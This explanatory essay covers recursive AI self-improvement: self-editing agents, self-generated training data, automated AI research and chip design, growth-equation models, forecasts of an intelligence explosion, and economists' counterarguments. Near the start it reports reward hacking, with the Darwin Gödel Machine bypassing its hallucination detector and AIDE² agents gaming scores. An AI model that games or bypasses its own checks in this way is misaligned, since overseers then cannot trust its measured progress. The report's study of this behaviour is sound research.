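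If its score is unreliable, a self-editing agent can raise the score without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), it sometimes bypassed the hallucination detector instead, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷.

The company Weco AI tried to prevent reward hacking in AIDE², a system in which one agent edits the code of another agent that does AI research. The edited agent then attempts tasks such as machine-learning engineering. The editing agent sees one set of scores, but the system uses a second, hidden set to choose which versions to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIDE² found seven successive improvements in eight days without human help. On separate tasks, the rate of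 reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, which is still concerning.

Weco also tested whether the improved agent was better at editing. It reached good results sooner than the old agent, but its best results were no better, so Weco did not claim that the system had become better at improving itself. These are the company's own findings, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 notes that outsiders have not yet fully reproduced them.

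### Making training material

Training a model on new material changes its weights directly. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The system trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the improved model then tries again. People still supply the problems and the answers.

Later systems require less human input. In Meta's Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model answers questions and grades the answers. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents the problems, and a program that runs code checks that each problem makes sense and that the solution is right. This gives the model an endless supply of exercises. Naam considers such software ideal for AI learning because it can check answers almost perfectly without waiting for people or the physical world.

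R-Zero trains two copies of a model in turn, one to set problems and the other to solve them. The setter gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time, which keeps the problems hard but not impossible. A small Qwen model gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. After several rounds, however, more of the answers that the system treated as correct were wrong. Without an independent check, the models had begun training on these errors, and their performance fell.

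AI can also write graders. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, an agent wrote a program to score the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot to get high scores. The aim was to raise the robot's body as high as possible. The agent's grader usually led the robot to jump, whereas graders from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted by hand often led it only to stand tall. The agent's grader also did slightly better than a standard one that rewarded height directly, scoring 0.372 against 0.348. The robot's network is far smaller than a language model, but here too one AI determines what another is rewarded for.

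SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a model write its own study plan for new information, including training examples and sometimes settings such as how long to train. The system trains the model on the plan, tests it and rewards plans that lead to better results. After two rounds, accuracy on questions about the new information rose from 32.7% to 47%, and a 7-billion-weight model's own study material worked better than material from the much larger GPT-4.1. But the system has to retrain and retest the model to judge each plan. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* adds that the model gets worse at earlier tasks as the updates accumulate.

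In November 2026 two papers used no training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion weights looks at its own wrong answers, decides which weights are responsible and edits them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model could test an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it, and that it submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

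This is the most literal case of a model improving itself, but it isn't yet recursive, because each session began from the original weights and the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. To make the process recursive, *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) proposes keeping each successful edit in the model and having the edited model make the next change.

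Powerful models can also train small ones, which Naam counts among the kinds of self-improvement that already work. Some training material remains hard for AI to obtain. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

### Running the experiments

An AI can also do the research that determines how a company trains its next model. Joe Spisak of Reflection AI describes the cycle in Hindustan Times. A researcher gives the AI a rough idea for making training more efficient. The AI designs an experiment, tests the idea on a small model, works out what helped and writes a plan for trying it at full scale. If the company adopts the plan, it produces a model with different weights.

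In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, used an AI agent to speed up the training of a chatbot he had built. The chatbot was about as capable as GPT-2, and he had spent months reducing its training time to just over two hours. The agent, called Autoresearch, cut the time to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and to 1 hour 39 minutes in another five, a total reduction of 18%. It chose better starting values, lengthened the stretch of text that the model could take into account and found that the model's attention was too diffuse. Karpathy said that none of these ideas was particularly novel, but he had missed them.

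Anthropic runs a similar test on each new Claude model, asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But both this test and Karpathy's can be scored by time, while most research questions have no such obvious score.

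Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which AI agents studied how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, came closer to ordinary research. People first measured how well the weak supervisor performed alone and how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers, then scored results by how much of the gap they closed. The two human researchers closed 23% of it. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. The scoring let the agents work on an open problem by trial and error, but a high score did not guarantee that a method would work on full-sized models.

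When there is no agreed way to score a finding, someone has to judge whether it is good. *Hyperagents* tested whether an AI could learn such judgement by having it predict which papers leading machine-learning conferences would accept. Its agents were right 71% of the time on unseen papers, compared with 63% for an earlier AI reviewer designed by people. But an AI that predicts reviewers' decisions may simply learn to reproduce their biases, and *Hyperagents* does not claim that its agents write good reviews.

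Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes an attempt to repeat the cycle on a larger model. A system called A-Evolve-Training tried different training methods on a language model with 30 billion weights and used each result to plan the next experiment. The model improved modestly over four rounds. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead to recursive self-improvement. He says that computer systems have refined themselves through feedback for decades, and that doing the research that produces a more powerful successor is much harder. His objection is strongest for agents that adjust settings people already understand, as Autoresearch did, and weaker for Anthropic's agents, which devised their own experiments on an open question.

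### Designing chips

AI can also improve the hardware it is trained on. Engineers describe circuits in specialised languages such as Verilog, so a language model can edit a circuit design much as it would edit a program. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The edited circuit had to pass tests verifying that it still worked correctly before engineers added the change to an upcoming chip.

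By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one of the system's circuits as "counterintuitive yet efficient" and said that Google had built it into the silicon. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), OpenAI has reported improvements of up to about 14% in its own chip designs, on a combined measure of power use, performance and area.

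Circuit design suits automation because a computer can test a design before anyone builds it. If the tests miss a fault, though, engineers can't fix the finished chip the way they would fix a program.

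## The case that the loop would run away

When AI does AI research, better software lets the same chips do more research, which brings the next improvement closer. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. If the speed of research grows by more than the work required, each round takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

### The growth equation

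Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems of a given ability. L is research effort, and c is a constant. The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate, so S doubles at regular intervals if the rate is constant.

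The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. At λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, once software is four times as efficient, improving it by another 1% takes twice as much effort.

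With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. But if AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in step with S, because more efficient software means more AI researchers. Putting S in place of L gives:

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

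The table shows what this means if λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months. The figures are in months, rounded.

| Returns to research | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| r = 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| r = 0.7 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 40 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so any number of doublings would fit within about 20 months. At r = 0.7, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation isn't enough to cause an explosion.

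The explosion would also be slow if r were only slightly above 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about four and a half years.

### Why the result is not really infinite

At r = 2 the equation gives infinitely efficient software after about 20 months, which is impossible. The infinity comes from the assumption that every gain, however small, speeds up research at once. In the example, the first ten doublings take just under 20 months and make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The next ten would take less than three weeks, and the last of those would take about six hours. No laboratory could design, train and test a new frontier model in six hours by any known method.

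Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to go round the loop, which he calls the generation time, rapidly approaches zero. He also points to the neglected possibility of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose that each round always takes three months, but software efficiency doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, and rises eightfold in the third and sixteenfold in the fourth. After a year the software would be 1,024 times as efficient, which is an explosion by any ordinary standard.

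Physical limits would eventually end runaway progress. A chip performs a limited number of operations per second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so better software can approach that minimum but not go below it. Better chips would perform more operations per second, but chips use energy and give off heat, and no signal inside them can travel faster than light. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think that progress could raise effective compute (computing power adjusted for the quality of the software) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reached such limits. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, so although their estimate is necessarily rough, a runaway loop would need only a small part of that increase to transform AI.

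### Forethought's version

The most developed modern argument comes from Forethought, a research organisation. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) starts with a hypothetical AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing and refining new systems. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". If a company ran many copies on the chips it already has, AI would do all the work in the software loop.

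Past data on research effort and algorithmic progress suggest that the gains could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. That would put r above 1 in the equation, and progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

This is an empirical claim, and researchers disagree about the value of r. Even if r is above 1 today, the loop would run away only if r stayed above 1 as the easy improvements ran out.

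Eth and Davidson also consider two obstacles that the simple equation leaves out. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and many experiments need a lot of compute. They reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could get faster as the loop proceeds. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a three-month training run to that level takes six weeks.

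This reply is only partly right, because a laboratory can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a training run and to train a more capable model. If it chooses the more capable model, the run still takes three months. To keep accelerating, the loop has to produce gains large enough to do both, or find ways to improve a model without retraining it from the beginning. Eth and Davidson conclude only that possible workarounds exist, which is enough to show that long training runs don't rule out an explosion.

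A follow-up paper asks how large the explosion would be. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the loop with a model derived from the same family of growth equations. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- how much ASARA speeds up software progress when a company first deploys it
- the returns to research, r
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits
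- how much less each extra researcher adds when many work in parallel

Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. A "year of progress" here means AI's recent yearly gains from software and additional compute combined. Better software alone would have to supply all of this progress, and any new chips arriving in the meantime would speed it up further.

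These percentages assume that AI has already automated AI research, so they do not give the chance of an explosion by any particular date. The 20% figure suggests that Davidson and Houlden consider the most dramatic outcomes unlikely even after AI research is automated.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale with an example from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Suppose a company has 30,000 copies of an AI, each as good at research as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After a million-fold improvement in software, it might have 30 million copies, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person and far more capable than any human expert. The larger number of copies accounts for a factor of 1,000 and their speed for a factor of 4. That leaves a factor of 250 for making each copy more capable, and how much more capable it would make them is the hardest part to estimate. Davidson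 and Houlden call their own model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could start an explosion even if the software loop never took off or soon ran out of improvements. It could do so by improving chip technology, or by improving the whole chain of software, chip design and chip production. They expect these explosions to begin more gradually but think they could eventually become very fast. Both routes need AI to speed up work in the physical world.

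### The *AI 2027* forecasts

Forethought's papers estimate what would happen after AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to predict when that will happen. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median dates, the ones they gave even odds of meeting, were somewhat later.

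At the end of 2025, the group's new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, and Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines in August 2026, and by November the group's forecast had returned to 2027.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone, with no human researchers, than on the best human team in the world without AI. Under this definition, people could still be useful in a team that includes AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work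 will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues made the change mainly because METR found that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. They calculate that the effect of AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive.

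They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | It continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that researchers report | The reports are accurate and growth is exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | The trend continues | Late 2027 |
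| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Uplift per point keeps rising at the recent rate | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 figure | The model is right about how automation speeds up research | February 2027 |

The last date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies AI's contribution has been growing more slowly.

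Most of these methods don't depend on the loop running away. The straight-line estimate, for example, assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace. The runaway argument matters more for what happens after an automated researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues give such high odds of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028 only because they expect such AI within months of an automated researcher.

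Several of the methods rely on the same recent figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and a figure near the bottom of that range would justify a much smaller change. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had failed to anticipate the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. They say they published quickly because the matter was urgent. They admit that the modelling may contain errors but doubt that any would overturn the main result.

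Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and takes the danger seriously, agrees with the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, when it is only a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project has never claimed to speak for a consensus. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that experts are nowhere near agreement and that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

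### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast has featured many of these researchers, also changed his mind in autumn 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He thinks AI will equal or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

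Patel's argument starts from how quickly AI mastered mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, he says, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each) in 88 hours. The philosopher Dan Williams says more cautiously that AI "appears to have solved" the problem with a computer-checked proof. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) also describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, that a mathematician at Anthropic found with Claude's help and others have independently verified.

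Patel thinks AI does well at mathematics because a computer can check the answers and a model can practise thousands of times. The model can then find results that people have missed, through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He believes AI research is similar, because much of it is trying plausible ideas and measuring whether they help. He therefore expects AI to go from mediocre to superhuman at research in the same way.

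He then estimates how much work an automated researcher could do. Today's AI already works at about 10 times human speed and needs no nights or weekends off. A week has 168 hours, so an AI would do 42 times as much as a person who works 40 hours. Patel puts the figure at roughly 50. Models train on practice tasks called reinforcement-learning environments, and he also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times as many of these as exist today. If engineers could build good ones for fields such as law and medicine, this would supply a missing step in the companies' claims, the one from skill at AI research to skill at everything else.

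The growth equation raises research effort to the power λ, so fifty times as much effort would produce less than fifty times as much progress. If λ were 0.5, progress would at first be about seven times as fast. That would still be an enormous change, but this estimate assumes that the automated researchers have enough compute to test their ideas.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest where checking is slow or unreliable. A proof that passes a computer check stays proved, but a training method that works on a small model may work less well on a large one, as happened in Anthropic's April experiment. Patel's argument therefore holds only if small experiments are a good guide to large models, or if there is enough compute to run many large experiments.

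Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research is an unusually good fit for AI's present strengths, and that automating it would soon bring the abilities AI still lacks. He is answering a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what the essay describes. Patel does not think today's AI can do most office work. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, and he thinks it is naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs.

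### What more sceptical observers think

Williams is sceptical of imminent superintelligence, but he gives one reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025. By contrast, Williams thinks a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. This record is better evidence about the growth of AI's abilities than about a runaway loop, which nobody has yet observed.

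Some people who expect much slower automation still give the explosion a substantial chance. In November 2026 Kokotajlo discussed the question with the AI researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that society would need a plan in either case.

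## The economists' case that the loop would slow down

The runaway argument assumes that improvements in AI do not become harder to find too quickly, and that a growing population of AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips. Many economists doubt one or both assumptions. In the growth equation, the first doubt concerns the exponent β. The second concerns L, because research effort may depend on chips as well as on the number of researchers, human or artificial.

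### Ideas get harder to find

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of economic growth. If a million researchers raised output by 1% a year, two million would raise it by 2%. The American economy now has 23 times as many researchers as in 1930, but according to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, its growth is no faster and may even have slowed.

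The best-known study of this pattern is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They count the researchers by dividing research and development spending by the wage of a skilled worker. If research productivity halves, it takes twice as many researchers to improve the technology by the same percentage.

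Bloom and colleagues also found falling research productivity in individual technologies, including crops, medicines and computer chips. They checked these because spreading researchers over more and more products could lower the economy-wide figure even if each product remained as easy to improve as before.

Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* describes this as growth of 35% a year, sustained for 50 years. Bloom and colleagues compiled the research spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and found that the research effort behind this growth had also risen exponentially. By 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year.

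### What Moore's law implies for the loop

An intelligence explosion requires returns to research, r, to be above 1, and Moore's law, though often cited against an explosion, implies an r of nearly 5. While research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, the computing power of a chip rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings. Dividing 20 by 4.2 gives r. Improvements can therefore get much harder to find without preventing an explosion.

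Chips did not improve explosively, because better chips did not do the research. Firms had to pay for the 18-fold increase in research effort. If better chips had supplied that effort, then under the growth equation with r = 5 and a first doubling that took six months, the fourth doubling would have taken about five weeks.

For the US economy as a whole, by contrast, Bloom and colleagues estimate that β has been about 3 since 1930, which makes r about a third if researchers work perfectly in parallel (λ = 1). Even if the technology did all its own research, each doubling would then take four times as long as the one before. If the first took 6 months, the fourth would take 32 years.

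So the loop could speed up or slow down even though ideas get harder to find. AI software might behave like chips, like the economy as a whole, or like neither, and estimates of its r fall on both sides of 1.

The difficulty probably also varies between areas of AI research. Tom Cunningham's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) compares possible improvements to apples on a tree, with the easy ones near the ground. Agents may quickly find the easy improvements in areas where experiments need few resources, such as prompts and scaffolding, while more of the improvements in pretraining are hard to reach. A burst of progress from the easy improvements could therefore fade even if plenty of good but harder ideas remained.

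Some researchers question whether ideas are getting harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who used more than four decades of data on American firms' research, patents and growth. They looked separately at how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, and their results cast doubt on the claim that it has become harder to turn research into ideas. If they are right, the economy-wide fall in research productivity may have little to do with how research works. The study challenges the chip figures less, because transistor counts measure the technology directly.

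The study by Bloom and colleagues is the one most often quoted against an intelligence explosion, but it is also an argument for putting AI to work on research. EIG points out that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which Amodei's "country of geniuses" would provide. If something other than a shortage of ideas is holding the economy back, extra geniuses would help less.

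### Labour cannot fully replace compute

Suppose AI systems give a laboratory 100 times as much research labour, but it gets no new chips. How much more research it can do depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and the extra labour can make up for the shortage of compute. They are complements if it is below 1, in which case the shortage of compute eventually limits how much research the laboratory can do.

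A standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs is:

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labour and C is compute. All three start at 1. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ).

When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas product, the square root of L times the square root of C, so a 100-fold increase in labour raises output 10-fold. When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes 2 / (1/L + 1/C). The same increase in labour then raises output only 1.98-fold, and no amount of extra labour could raise it more than 2-fold.

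The second formula also gives the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length. A driver who covers the first leg instantly and the second at the usual speed only doubles the average speed. In the laboratory, thinking and coding correspond to the first leg, and waiting for experiments corresponds to the second.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Most that labour alone can achieve |
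|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is below 1 and compute stays fixed, output has a ceiling. Putting R in place of L in the growth equation shows that progress then has to slow down, even if r is well above 1, because research output stops rising while improvements keep getting harder to find.

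Showing that labour and compute are complements does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the height of the ceiling matters as much as its existence. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, research reaches the ceiling almost immediately. At 0.9, research could first speed up by a factor of several hundred, which might transform the world before anyone noticed a shortage of chips.

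The result also depends on the weights given to compute and labour. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. It quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". In a Cobb-Douglas product with constant returns to scale, this would mean an exponent of 0.7 for compute and 0.3 for labour. A 100-fold increase in labour would then speed up research only about 4-fold, compared with 10-fold under equal weights. One researcher's guess is weak evidence, but it suggests that equal weights may overstate labour's contribution.

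All these examples also assume that 100 times as many AI researchers do 100 times as much useful work. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports Naam's argument that large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. The economist Alex Imas and his co-authors Andrew Koh and Shane Legg distinguish agents' competence at individual skills from their ability to work together, which Imas says most benchmarks don't yet track. An AI could therefore score well on every research task and still work poorly in a team of thousands.

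### Garicano and Imas's analysis

In mid-November 2026 Imas and Luis Garicano, a professor at the London School of Economics, applied the economists' questions to AI. Their post, *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, compares AI progress with research spending. Smith reports that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

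The two trends can coexist because spending has grown even faster than progress. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to gain 10 points on a capability index one year, and $3 billion to gain 15 points the next. Its progress is 50% faster, but each point now costs $200 million instead of $100 million. If the company could no longer triple its spending, progress might slow down again.

This is a good reason not to assume the recent acceleration will continue indefinitely. It is weaker evidence against a runaway loop, because the research effort needed for each improvement would rise under any value of β above zero, including values low enough for an explosion. It rose steadily throughout Moore's law, where r was about 5. For the loop to run away, each improvement must add more to research effort than the next one requires, and rising requirements alone don't rule that out.

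Spending is also an awkward measure of AI research effort. It includes chips for experiments and training runs as well as salaries, which competition for a few well-known researchers can push up. If a company buys more chips for the same number of researchers, the higher cost per point may reflect a need for compute, which is the second brake, rather than a shortage of ideas. Separating the two requires data on labour and compute that companies mostly keep private.

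The choice of unit also matters, because an index such as the ECI has no natural scale. A point gained in 2026 may not represent the same amount of progress as one gained in 2023. If recent points represent more progress, the cost per point overstates how much harder research has become, and if they represent less, it understates this.

In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel introduces Imas as a professor at the University of Chicago and Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind. His employer competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and would benefit if investors believed in rapid progress, so his doubts are hard to dismiss as hype. But a company that wants to avoid strict regulation might welcome an argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, and neither incentive shows whether the analysis is right.

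In *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, Garicano called AI's likely impact "huge" and compared it to the industrial revolution. He expects productivity growth to accelerate, but less than many people in Silicon Valley predict, because slow steps such as clinical trials will hold it back.

### Replies to the two brakes

People who expect an explosion usually accept that experiments need compute, but they argue that a better researcher needs less of it. Suppose nine out of ten experiments at a laboratory are useless, because they have bugs or because somebody could have predicted the result. A researcher who ran only the useful tenth would learn as much with a tenth of the chips. In the formula, this makes each unit of compute more productive, so the ceiling rises whenever the researchers' judgement improves, even if the elasticity stays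 at 0.5.

This reply depends on research taste, at which Favaro and Clark found Claude still much worse than people. An AI without it might use 100 times the labour to run 100 times as many poor experiments. Better judgement also has limits, because a laboratory can save the compute used on wasteful experiments only once, and nobody can predict how every new training method will behave without testing it.

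Eth and Davidson also reply that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. More efficient software would then increase both labour and effective experiment compute. If it increased them equally, the elasticity of substitution between them would no longer matter, because neither would become scarce relative to the other.

As with training runs, however, a laboratory may instead use the gain to build more capable models. If researchers have to experiment on models close to the frontier, they can then run no more tests than before. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated whether compute and labour have been substitutes or complements at AI companies, and the result depended on whether the calculation allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

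A third reply is that the historical data come from human researchers. When firms expand research 18-fold, they may have to hire less talented people, and every newcomer needs years of training. These problems, rather than harder ideas, could explain part of the measured fall in research productivity. An AI company could copy its best artificial researcher as many times as its chips allowed, and every copy would start fully trained. But copies of one model are likely to produce the same ideas, so they could duplicate each other's work more than people do.

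The historical data on compute have a similar gap, because AI companies have generally hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. They have never had 100 times the labour on the same chips, so any estimate of what would happen if they did has to extrapolate far beyond the data. This is a problem for both confident optimists and sceptics.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* offers an economic counterargument, criticising a growth model in which new ideas improve every task alike. In practice, a shortage makes it profitable to work on whatever is scarce. If experiments were holding back AI research, companies would direct their automated researchers towards smaller experiments, faster chips or ways to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. These efforts could ease the bottleneck, but they might fail, since a bottleneck can persist because it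 is hard to remove.

The same essay identifies another way economists' models can miss the loop. In the model it criticises, ideas raise the productivity of tasks, higher productivity raises output, and some of the extra output pays for research that produces more ideas. But an AI that directly improves the next AI doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

### Economists on both sides

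Many economists take the possibility of very rapid growth seriously. Philip Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, and Anton Korinek surveyed the theoretical literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They distinguish between AI that lets capital "self-replicate", by replacing human labour in production, and AI that lets it "self-improve", by replacing human labour in research. The second speeds up growth further. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. This conclusion leaves open how soon the loop could produce such AI.

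Economists also wrote the most detailed model of the loop, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. METR says two of its researchers wrote the paper with seven other economists because METR wants to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate. In this model, the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak connection can offset several strong ones. If a 10% gain in capability raised research output by 8%, and each 1% rise in research output raised capability by 0.5%, the loop would return only a 4% gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

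Karthik Tadepalli uses a different approach and reaches a similarly undecided conclusion. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), he asks what it would take for software progress to accelerate with both compute and human labour fixed. AI would have to become capable of a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans would hold back progress. It would also have to become more efficient at the tasks it already does, or the fixed stock of chips would limit how much it could do. Very fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

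Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued about AI takeoff for many years, is more doubtful that an explosion is coming. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* Hanson lists other interpretations, including a one-time jump, companies optimising for the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. According to Smith, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hanson could still be right about reinforcement learning, because a company can change how it uses compute without changing how fast the total grows.

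Hanson's deeper disagreement is about what makes people intelligent. He suspects that clever people mostly have better brain hardware for learning many separate skills, rather than a few general tricks that work everywhere. If he is right, an AI could become superhuman at mathematics and coding without learning other jobs much more easily.

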